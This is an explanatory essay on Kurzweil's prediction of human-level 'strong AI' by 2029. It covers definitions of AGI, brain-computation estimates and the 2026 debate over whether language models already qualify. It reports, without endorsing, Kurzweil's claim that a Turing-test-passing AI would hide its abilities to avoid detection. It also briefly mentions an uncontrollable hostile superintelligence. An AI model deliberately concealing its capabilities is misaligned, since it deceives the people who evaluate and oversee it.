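# Human-Level "Strong AI" as the Third Technological Revolution: What the Claim Means and What Would Count as Achieving It

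## The claim and its terms

The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence that matches the range of human intelligence and then exceeds it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that strong AI would arrive around 2029 and would be the most important of three technological revolutions in the first half of the 21st century, the other two being genetics and nanotechnology.

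As of late 2026, that date is about three years away, and people who follow the field closely disagree about whether the event has already happened. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that human-level AI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither offered a definition or a test. Some of the dispute is about facts, but much of it is about what the terms mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise attributes much of the apparent disagreement over forecast dates to differences in definition.

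### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Kurzweil set out the scheme in the book's fifth chapter, "GNR: Three Overlapping Revolutions". The letters stand for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In the genetics revolution, Kurzweil expected people to understand and reprogram the information processes that underlie life, which would end nearly all disease and slow and then reverse ageing. He thought this revolution was already under way in 2005. Nanotechnology is the ability to rebuild the physical world, including human bodies and brains, molecule by molecule. Its mature form would be an assembler, a device that turns information directly into physical products.

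The revolutions overlap because Kurzweil expected each to speed up the others. He saw a sensible case for either strong AI or full nanotechnology coming first. Strong AI could solve the remaining design problems for assemblers, while nanotechnology could supply the computers that strong AI needs and microscopic robots to scan a working brain from the inside. He ultimately expected nanotechnology around 2025 and strong AI around 2029. Strong AI is therefore third both in the list and in the expected order of arrival, but the scheme doesn't require the other two revolutions to be finished first.

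In Kurzweil's account, the three revolutions also bring increasing dangers. Genetic engineering would cure diseases but make engineered viruses possible. Mature nanotechnology would protect people from those viruses but bring self-replicating devices that are far more dangerous. Strong AI would protect people from those devices but bring the danger of a hostile intelligence greater than any human one. Kurzweil offered a strategy for this last danger later in the book, though he conceded in the GNR chapter that superintelligence "innately cannot be controlled".

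### Why "robotics" means intelligence

The label R, for robotics, is a little unfortunate. Kurzweil opened the chapter by describing human-level robots, but wrote in the section on robotics that the real issue is strong AI. He rejected the usual argument for talking about robots, which is that an intelligence needs a body before it can affect anything. He argued that a capable enough intelligence will find ways to act on the world, including building bodies for itself. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article for the magazine *The Futurist*, he explained that by "robotic" he meant artificial intelligence of every kind, not mainly humanoid machines.

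Kurzweil had another reason for dropping the emphasis on bodies, though it fits poorly with the first. He argued that physical skill is already part of intelligence, since the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, contains more than half of the brain's neurons. But if that is right, a system that can prove theorems but cannot tidy a kitchen has not matched the full range of human intelligence. Kurzweil's own checklist does not settle whether strong AI needs physical skill. A cartoon he designed for a 1999 book shows a man putting up signs that name things only people can do. The signs still on the wall include cleaning a house, driving a car, having common sense, reviewing a film, holding a press conference and translating speech. In 2005 Kurzweil picked out the last three as the hardest, because they require a human grasp of language, and wrote that the era of strong AI would have started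 once those signs came down. His account therefore puts much more emphasis on language than on physical skill.

Kurzweil ranked this revolution as the most profound because he considered intelligence the most powerful force in the universe. In his view, a more intelligent process outcompetes a less intelligent one, and a sufficiently intelligent one can foresee obstacles and get around them. Nanotechnology is powerful but not necessarily intelligent, so people can at least try to manage it. He compared the arrival of strong AI in importance to the arrival of biology. His ranking depends on treating intelligence as something engineers can isolate and amplify.

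Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology. He argued that nonbiological intelligence should still count as human because it would grow out of human civilisation and be based partly on a model of the human brain. When he wrote that strong AI exceeds human intelligence, he meant the intelligence of people without technological enhancements.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle had already used the term "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) for the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program thereby explains human thought. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued that strong AI is false because running a program is never enough for understanding.

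Kurzweil's "strong AI" concerns what a machine can do, while Searle's concerns whether it has a mind. If Searle is right, a machine could outperform every person at every task and still understand nothing. The thesis he attacked also applied to machines with modest abilities. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Supporters of strong AI in Searle's sense held that even this program literally understood the story, though nobody would have called it strong AI in Kurzweil's sense.

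*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects published definitions in this area, including one that requires a strong AI to be conscious. Kurzweil's definition does not include this requirement.

### From strong AI to AGI

Most people now call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The researcher Mark Gubrud was apparently the first to use the term, in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that were at least as complex and fast as the human brain, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. For an arms race, it mattered whether they could replace people in running a mine, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

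The people who spread the term had not read Gubrud. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in "2002 or so" and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001.

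Goertzel and Pennachin had considered Kurzweil's "strong AI", which by Goertzel's account meant nearly the same thing, and had two complaints about it. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a needless insult to a chess computer as good as IBM's Deep Blue. And philosophers already used the phrase in Searle's sense. (Goertzel glosses that sense as the view that whatever behaves as if it has a mind should count as having one. Searle's own wording is about programs rather than behaviour.)

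The book's definition of AGI, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the abilities to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. It does not mention human beings, so a flexible learner might in principle qualify even if it were worse than a person at nearly everything, whereas Gubrud's AGI is a replacement for a person.

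That difference points to two scales, breadth and level. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), illustrates them with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A large language model is a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections) trained on vast amounts of text, at first simply to predict the next word. Current ones also handle images, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, and these are the systems people mean when they argue over whether AGI is here.

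Narrow AI, in Kurzweil's usage, performs one specific function that once required human intelligence, and does so at least as well as people do. In 2005 he thought the era of narrow AI was well under way, and he expected the systems to become gradually less narrow. Superintelligence is at the far end of both scales. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

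Human-level AI lies somewhere in between, and its definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists several in current use. One requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work. Another requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A third requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* adopts this third standard but excludes physical work, which it places under "Replacement AI", a separate term for systems that make human labour economically obsolete. A machine could meet one of these standards years before it met another.

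### Where Kurzweil put the bar

Kurzweil's book contains the same problem. It defines strong AI as artificial intelligence that *exceeds* human intelligence, but it marks strong AI's arrival by a machine passing the Turing test, which Kurzweil described as comparable to matching an average, educated human.

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950, calling it the "imitation game". A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. According to *Beyond Interpretable Benchmarks* (2023), the machine passes if the judge cannot distinguish it from a human.

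One of the definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as people are beyond mice. Kurzweil's definition of strong AI sounds like AI+, but his test detects only the first level, AI.

He was aware of the distance and expected machines to close it in time. Machines can copy what they have learned to one another and can combine peak skills that no single person has, so he thought a machine that matched human intelligence would necessarily go on to surpass it, though not instantly. He suggested that a hundred people from a shopping mall would not get very far if asked to improve human intelligence, and that a machine that had just passed the Turing test would be in about the same position.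 A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, but machines would need time to reach that level. He therefore expected a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029, followed by a period of consolidation in the 2030s and the Singularity in the mid-2040s. The Singularity is his name for the period in which human intelligence multiplies by a factor of billions.

The book is therefore best read as setting 2029 as the date for the lower bar, with the definition describing what soon follows. Kurzweil's later statements make this reading harder to maintain. Discussing his newer book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, on the radio programme Science Friday, he recalled predicting the Turing test "and also AGI" by 2029, where AGI means that a computer can do anything a human can. In a *Guardian* interview quoted by ZME Science, he described AGI as doing everything any human can do "to a superior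 level". He conceded there that AGI sounds harder than the Turing test but said it was coming at the same time, and he allowed that the best people might stay ahead for a few years after 2029 in skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. On the podcast network TWiT, he said AGI must match the experts in every field at once. The date is still 2029, but the bar has moved from an educated adult to all the experts together, so a system that meets the 2005 test could fall well short of the later descriptions.

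### The claim in five parts

"Strong AI will be the third technological revolution" is a bundle of claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next. It divides into five:

1. There is a threshold that deserves to be called human-level, and people can recognise when a machine has crossed it. Kurzweil did not expect a clean moment. He predicted that early announcements would fail under scrutiny, and that by the time most people agreed, the real crossing would be long past. AGI Society notes that no empirical test for AGI has general acceptance.
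2. Computer hardware reaches the capacity of the human brain. The common unit here is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them that a machine performs each second. Kurzweil counted in "calculations per second", a similar measure, and Kurzweil put one brain at 10<sup>16</sup> and all human brains together at about 10<sup>26</sup>.
3. Software reaches human level as well. Kurzweil expected researchers to work out how each region of the brain operates, and to add those principles to the methods that AI already had.
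4. All of this happens around 2029.
5. The result is a revolution, on a scale that justifies the company Kurzweil put it in. Other writers count differently, with agriculture as the first revolution, industry as the second and AI as the third, which sets a different standard of comparison.

Kurzweil could be right about some of these and wrong about others. Hardware might match the brain while nobody knows what software to run on it. Software might reach human level with little help from neuroscience, in which case his forecast would be right but his explanation for it wrong. The fifth part also depends heavily on the first, because where the threshold is set affects how much changes when a machine crosses it. Kurzweil himself expected that reaching the level of the average educated adult would only start a consolidation lasting more than a decade.

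## Why Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil reached 2029 by combining two estimates. He thought that by about 2020 a thousand dollars would buy as much computation as a human brain performs, and that software able to use it in a human-like way would take about a decade longer. The first estimate depends on a long trend in the price of computing and on a calculation of the brain's capacity. The second depends on how quickly neuroscientists could work out what each part of the brain does.

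### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the trend the law of accelerating returns. He applies it to all evolutionary processes, including technology. In his account, such a process speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were designing computers on other computers, which worked out many of the details. If each improvement makes the next one easier, capability doubles at regular intervals instead of growing by a fixed amount each year.

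A second feedback loop is economic. Cheaper computing finds more uses and attracts more investment, so Kurzweil expected the growth rate itself to rise. He plotted 49 machines from the 20th century by price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. Price-performance took three years to double at the start of the century, two years in the middle, and about one year by 2005. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), charted a similar acceleration, from a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940 (a doubling every four years) to a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980 (a doubling every two).

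Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth in any single technology usually stops, as it does when rabbits fill up a new habitat. Progress with a given method follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. But by the time one method levels off, another is usually ready to replace it. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors, which were already selling in portable radios, then replaced them.

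Kurzweil saw Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as only the latest stretch of a longer trend in computing. Chips were the fifth technology in that trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected chips to reach their limit before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow. He also pointed out that the trend is older than the chip industry, in reply to people who thought Moore's law held only because chip makers planned around it. Physics does impose a final limit, but Kurzweil thought it was very distant, because a kilogram of matter could eventually perform 10<sup>42</sup> calculations per second without giving off much heat.

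### How much computing a brain does

To turn the trend into a date, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Nobody can measure this directly, so he took a piece of the nervous system that researchers understood well enough to imitate with a program, counted the computation the program needed, and scaled up to the whole brain.

The best-known case is the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which starts processing an image before sending it on. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calculated the computing power needed to match it. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second, for a total of ten million detections a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions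 a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain. Kurzweil scaled by weight instead, using a factor of 75,000, and got the same answer after rounding.

He added two more cases. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts had built software that locates sounds, partly from the difference between their arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second. The brain regions responsible contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would again need about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. In the second case, a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. With about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons in the brain, that gives 10<sup>15</sup>.

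Kurzweil took the rough agreement among the three estimates as a sign that they were in the right range. To be safe, he used 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times the highest estimate and a hundred times the other two.

These figures are for reproducing what a brain region does without simulating its cells. Kurzweil compared this to implants, then in testing, that regulate insulin as a pancreas does without simulating each pancreatic cell. Moravec noted that the retina estimate allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which is probably too few to simulate a real neuron that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. The estimate assumes efficient programs that imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time.

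Copying a particular person, with their memories and personality, might require the cellular detail as well. Kurzweil estimated the computation needed for this by counting the connections between neurons. About 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 1,000 connections each make 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Each connection can act about 200 times a second, which gives roughly 10<sup>16</sup> events a second. Modelling one event in full takes about 1,000 calculations, so the total is roughly 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second. He treated this as an upper bound that strong AI did not need to reach.

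Kurzweil argued that even a huge error in the estimate would hardly matter, because on an exponential curve it would add only a few years. If 10<sup>16</sup> were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come about eight years later. If it were a million times too low, the delay would be about fifteen years, and if it were a billion times too low, about twenty-one. These figures depend heavily on growth speeding up. Each factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, and he allowed eight years for the first ten, seven for the next ten and six for the ten after that.

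### When a thousand dollars buys a brain

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing capacity before cheaper machines did. IBM's Blue Gene/L, due for completion around the time his 2005 book came out, was already above the lowest brain estimates at 3.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach 10<sup>16</sup> early in the 2010s. But the timing of AI depended on when such hardware would become cheap. Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one imitation human when millions of inexpensive real ones are available.

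A personal computer in 2005 performed a little over 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second. Reaching 10<sup>16</sup> at the same price requires a ten-million-fold increase, or just over 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, that happens in 2028. Kurzweil's own curve gives 2025 because its doubling time shrinks.

He then brought the date forward to about 2020 by counting on two shortcuts. Chips designed for one kind of calculation can be a thousand times better value on repetitive work, and he expected a brain simulation to involve a lot of it. At least 99% of the computing capacity on the internet was also idle, and borrowing it could add another factor of a hundred or more. He estimated that the special chips alone would save about eight years, so the 2020 date did not depend on both shortcuts working.

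Kurzweil reached a similar date by estimating the capacity of human memory. A chess master knows about 100,000 board positions, and Shakespeare used nearly 100,000 word meanings. Kurzweil assumed that an expert typically knows 100,000 items in their field, guessed that professional knowledge might be as little as 1% of everything a person knows, and allowed a million bits for each item. The total is 10<sup>13</sup> bits, and he expected that much computer memory to cost a thousand dollars by about 2018.

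The weak point in this calculation is the doubling time. If price-performance doubled every 18 months instead of every year, the same 23 doublings would take until about 2040. That modest slowdown would delay the hardware longer than a thousandfold underestimate of the brain's computing power would.

### Moravec's flood

Moravec had been making this kind of forecast for longer than Kurzweil, and his account of his revisions is a useful check on it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says that his first version, from 1974, put the brain at about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, based on a count of its switching operations. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead and got 10<sup>13</sup>. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>. Although the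 estimate grew tenfold between the second and third versions, the forecast went from a $10,000 computer in 2020 or 2030 to a $1,000 computer in about 2030, because prices had been falling faster than he had assumed.

The same account describes Moravec's disagreement with his adviser, John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy thought computers were already fast enough and the field lacked ideas, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought it lacked computing power. For decades AI researchers had worked on machines that performed about a million instructions a second. When they got machines a hundred times faster in the 1990s, robots began to do things that had previously been hopeless, such as driving long distances at speed. If Moravec was right, AI's disappointing record before 1990 is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to achieve,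 because nobody had yet tried with enough hardware.

Moravec also supplied the image that Kurzweil quotes at the start of his discussion of strong AI, in which human abilities form a landscape and computer performance is a flood that slowly covers it. The water covered the lowlands of arithmetic and record-keeping in the middle of the 20th century, and by the late 1990s it had reached the foothills of chess and theorem-proving. *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces a version in which the peaks carry labels such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Everybody lives on those peaks, so most people feel safe and notice little until the water is close. Moravec wrote that once the water covers the highest peaks, machines will be able to discuss any subject as intelligently as any person, and it will be self-evident that they have minds.

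Kurzweil wrote that a machine's performance in each field tends to go from pathetic to daunting in a short time, as the world champion Garry Kasparov found in chess.

Moravec, however, expected machines to take another half century to match the most difficult human abilities. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with brains of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. His hardware forecast fits Kurzweil's fairly well, but his date is about twenty years later. The case for 2029 in particular therefore depends on Kurzweil's plan for the software.

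### Getting the software from the brain

Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence depended on software as well as fast hardware. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, conceded that software was the more controversial half, and that without it "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He proposed studying the one system that already had the software, the brain, which he called reverse engineering. The brain took billions of years to evolve, but researchers with the right instruments can look inside it and see how it works.

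Kurzweil expected better scanners to let researchers model the brain in detail. He believed that the resolution of brain scanning, in both space and time, was doubling every year, and he expected that by the 2020s microscopic robots would observe neurons from inside the brain's capillaries. Researchers would use the data to build a mathematical model of each region, run it on a computer, and compare its performance with the real region's. In 2005 he counted models of a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred. Watts's model of hearing was one of his main examples because it followed five parallel auditory pathways and ran in real time. From these early models, he projected detailed models of every region by the late 2020s, and he called that date conservative.

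Kurzweil used the size of the genome to answer the objection that the brain is too complicated to understand. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million, less than the program for Microsoft Word. Slightly more than half of that describes the brain. An adult brain contains about a billion times as much information as the genome, but it acquires the rest through growth and experience. In the cerebellum, for example, the genome specifies the basic wiring pattern once and the growing brain repeats it billions of times, so a researcher who understands the pattern does not have to trace every copy.

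Kurzweil's plan was to find the brain's operating principles and use them without copying most of its biology. He compared this with flight. Once scientists understood how air behaves over a curved surface, engineers could exploit the effect on a much larger scale without using feathers. He expected strong AI to combine new methods learned from the brain with working methods AI already had, including expert systems (rules written down from interviews with specialists), networks that combine probabilities, neural networks, and genetic algorithms, which breed solutions by mutation and selection. Some of its parts would come directly from the brain, some would only be inspired by it, and others would have nothing to do with it.

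A machine built this way would still start out knowing almost nothing. Kurzweil had spent decades developing systems that recognise printed characters and speech, and had found that training them was the hardest and most important part. He expected a machine with brain-like learning methods to teach itself from what people had put online, completing the equivalent of a twenty-year human education in a few weeks or less. He thought it would then have the command of language and general knowledge to pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

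### Why matching people would mean passing them

Kurzweil argued that a machine with the full range of human intelligence would be more capable than a person from the start, because it would also keep computers' existing advantages.

The most important of these is copying, because only one machine has to learn a skill the slow way. One of Kurzweil's companies spent years training a single research computer to recognize continuous speech, correcting its mistakes over thousands of hours of recordings. Customers could then load the result onto their own computers in seconds. People cannot transfer a learned skill, such as speaking French, to one another this way. As Moravec put it, every customer's copy of such software is "born" fully educated.

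Machines can also store billions of facts exactly, work without tiring, and combine their computing power on one problem and then separate again. Electronic circuits were already more than a million times faster than the connections between neurons. A machine also would not have to specialise. One person may master musical composition and another transistor design, but nobody has the time, or perhaps the brain, to reach the top in every field. Kurzweil asked whether "human-level" composing meant Beethoven's level or the average person's. He expected machines to match the best person in each skill and then do better.

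Kurzweil also expected machines to apply human abilities more widely than people do. Evolution made people good at recognising faces and spoken words but not at spotting patterns in financial data. A machine that had mastered the underlying method of pattern recognition could apply it to both.

None of these advantages depends on a theory of intelligence, because any software has them. Most of the argument holds if human-level ability can exist as software and that software runs on ordinary, reasonably cheap hardware.

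### Why the 2030s would be a period of consolidation

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". Some people took this to mean that the first human-level machine would immediately set off a runaway process, with each generation of AI building a smarter one in less time than the last.

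Kurzweil accepted the logic but disagreed about the timing. Even if the hundred people in his shopping-mall example could think faster and remember more, they could not immediately improve on human intelligence, because they lack the expertise. A machine that had only just passed the Turing test would first have to acquire that expertise across many fields.

For the next stage, Kurzweil borrowed a harder test from the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. A member of the US National Academy questions a computer and an elite scientist from the member's own field, without knowing which is which, and the test is repeated in three fields. Kurzweil expected machines to pass in some fields at about the same time as they passed the ordinary Turing test, because he didn't think technical reasoning was necessarily harder than common sense. He expected passing in every field to take longer. He thought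 this test might matter more than Turing's, since a machine that passed it could improve its own design.

Kurzweil also projected the world's total computing capacity. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all human brains together. He did not consider this enough to count as the Singularity. He set that date at 2045 because he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second by the mid-2040s, so that a trillion dollars would buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains. This projection is very steep, since going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> takes 30 doublings and price-performance would have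 to double about every five months.

### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity, as well as the law of accelerating returns. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. He now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, up from about a year in the earlier book.

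The bigger change is in the software. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil divides AI into two schools. In the symbolic school, people write rules for the machine to follow. Kurzweil thinks this approach runs into a "complexity ceiling" because rules interact. A set of *n* rules has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 possible combinations, and any of them might produce a mistake. Ten rules have 1,023 combinations, and a hundred rules have more than 10<sup>30</sup>. Eventually, each rule added to fix one mistake creates more than one new mistake.

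Kurzweil's opinion of Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down all of common sense as rules, shows how far his view had moved. In 2005 he suggested that human superiority in common-sense reasoning might not be so clear once Cyc contained a hundred million items. In 2024 he used Cyc as an example of a system that faces the complexity ceiling.

The other school, connectionism, uses neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a signal if the total is high enough. To train a network to recognise corgis, for example, researchers show it labelled photographs with and without corgis. After each answer, the training program strengthens the connections that led towards the right answer and weakens the others. Nobody has to write a rule for what a corgi looks like. Kurzweil sees a key advantage in this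 method's ability to solve problems "without understanding them".

That is close to the opposite of the 2005 plan, in which people would first understand how intelligence works and then engineer it. It also gives hardware a larger role. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer network, told Kurzweil that adding more layers should overcome its limitations. For decades such networks needed more computing power and training data than was practical. In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof of what single-layer networks could not do, and most of the funding disappeared. Between then and 2016, by Kurzweil's figures, computing became about 2.8 billion times cheaper, and networks with many layers became practical. On the newer plan, cheap hardware and large amounts of data produce much of the software that, on the earlier plan, someone would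 still have had to discover after the hardware arrived.

According to the Cato Institute's review of the book, Kurzweil describes the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of its higher thinking, as one simple module of about 100 neurons repeated many times. In his account, these modules learn patterns and organise themselves into hierarchies. He believes that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is re-creating these powers. He now uses the brain to help explain why the method works, whereas in 2005 he expected the method to come from the brain.

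Kurzweil did not think the AI systems of 2024 had reached human level. According to JD Supra's summary of this part of the book, he saw three remaining gaps: the systems forgot the earlier parts of long inputs, lacked a robust model of how the real world works, and missed social cues such as tone of voice and humour. He expected all three gaps to close by 2029.

Kurzweil also changed his account of what happens at that point. In the 2024 book, an AI that passes the Turing test will already be far beyond the best people in most fields, not just level with an average educated adult. It will have to hide this, because solving any maths problem instantly would give it away. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the book, Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and "immediately soar past" it. That seems to leave little room for a decade of consolidation. The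 2030s are now mainly the decade in which people start connecting their brains to AI. Kurzweil has also become more modest about the end point. In 2005 he expected human intelligence to have multiplied by billions by the mid-2040s, but in 2024 he expected it to have multiplied by millions.

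## The view that human-level AI is already here

Kurzweil still expects human-level AI in 2029, but some researchers think it has already arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues), a comment article published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that current large language models have general intelligence if individual people do. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science and philosophy. They reached this conclusion after about a year of discussion.

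### What counts as general intelligence

They start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They explain this in terms of breadth, which is ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, which is doing these things well.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, discusses the article and quotes its admission that any exact threshold for breadth and depth is arbitrary. The article relies on clear cases instead. People have general intelligence, which the article assumes without argument, and a pocket calculator lacks it. The question is then whether a language model has the kind of range a person has.

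Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists four things that Chen and colleagues do not require of human-level AI. It does not have to be perfect, since even experts make mistakes in their own subjects. It does not have to do every cognitive task, because no person can. People cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and this does not count against their intelligence. The AI also does not have to work like a human brain or be superintelligent. Chen and colleagues think AI companies confuse the matter by asking for profitable traits, such as perfect reliability or instant learning, that nobody expects of a person.

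The argument relies heavily on comparing AI with individual people. Nobody is a competent physicist, lawyer, translator and programmer at once, so a model that does all four jobs fairly well has more breadth than any person. Kurzweil's recent standard, which requires AI to match the experts in every field, is much higher. His 2005 standard of an average, educated adult is closer to theirs, and if they are right, machines reached roughly that level at least three years ahead of his schedule.

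Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the definition is circular because it explains intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks, which people usually explain as tasks that take intelligence. He also finds the definition too broad to separate real intelligence from mimicry. He would define intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He is right that a list of tasks cannot settle whether a machine really thinks, but Kurzweil's claim is about what machines can do, and a list of tasks is good enough to test that if people can agree on the list.

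### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues propose judging AI's intelligence as people judge one another's, from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They do not think any single test is decisive. Instead, they use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis best accounts for the evidence. As a system succeeds in more unrelated fields, general ability becomes a better explanation than a collection of separate tricks. Feser rejects this approach because he thinks performance cannot show whether intelligence is real or simulated.

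The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Models had reached it by 2025, when judges in one Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached this tier too. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries and consistent superiority over leading experts. They did not claim that any model had reached it, and their argument does not depend on it, since very few people would qualify either.

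One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on another philosophy blog, thought this comparison too generous to the models. It doesn't require a model to match number theorists at number theory, because no person masters every field, yet the model has far more data, memory and energy than any person. The contributor compared this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. This is a reasonable complaint about efficiency, but it matters less for Kurzweil's claim, since he counted memory and computing power among a machine's advantages.

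### Bodies, goals and learning

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, mostly in a few sentences each. Some of the replies are better than others.

Critics often argue that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it only communicated by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story objects that their definition is about tasks humans can do, some of which involve movement, so it is odd to dismiss a requirement for physical skill as human-centred bias. Will Conner adds that critics usually worry about whether a system can receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, which Hawking could do.

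The Hawking example shows that a person can lose most movement and remain intelligent. It is much weaker evidence that a system which has never had a body can match the range of human abilities. The word "almost" in the definition allows some physical skills to be missing, but probably not all of them.

The reply about goals also needs more argument, though events since February have strengthened it. Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner thinks general intelligence plausibly requires the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Anyone who agrees with Conner will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent.

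But models have become better at some of what Conner describes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without verbal instructions. This ability is still far short of being able to decide what to spend a year on.

The reply about learning is the weakest of the three. Children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but general intelligence includes the ability to cope with new situations. If the rules of chess changed, the player who took a year would probably adapt much faster. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book explicitly requires this ability to adapt.

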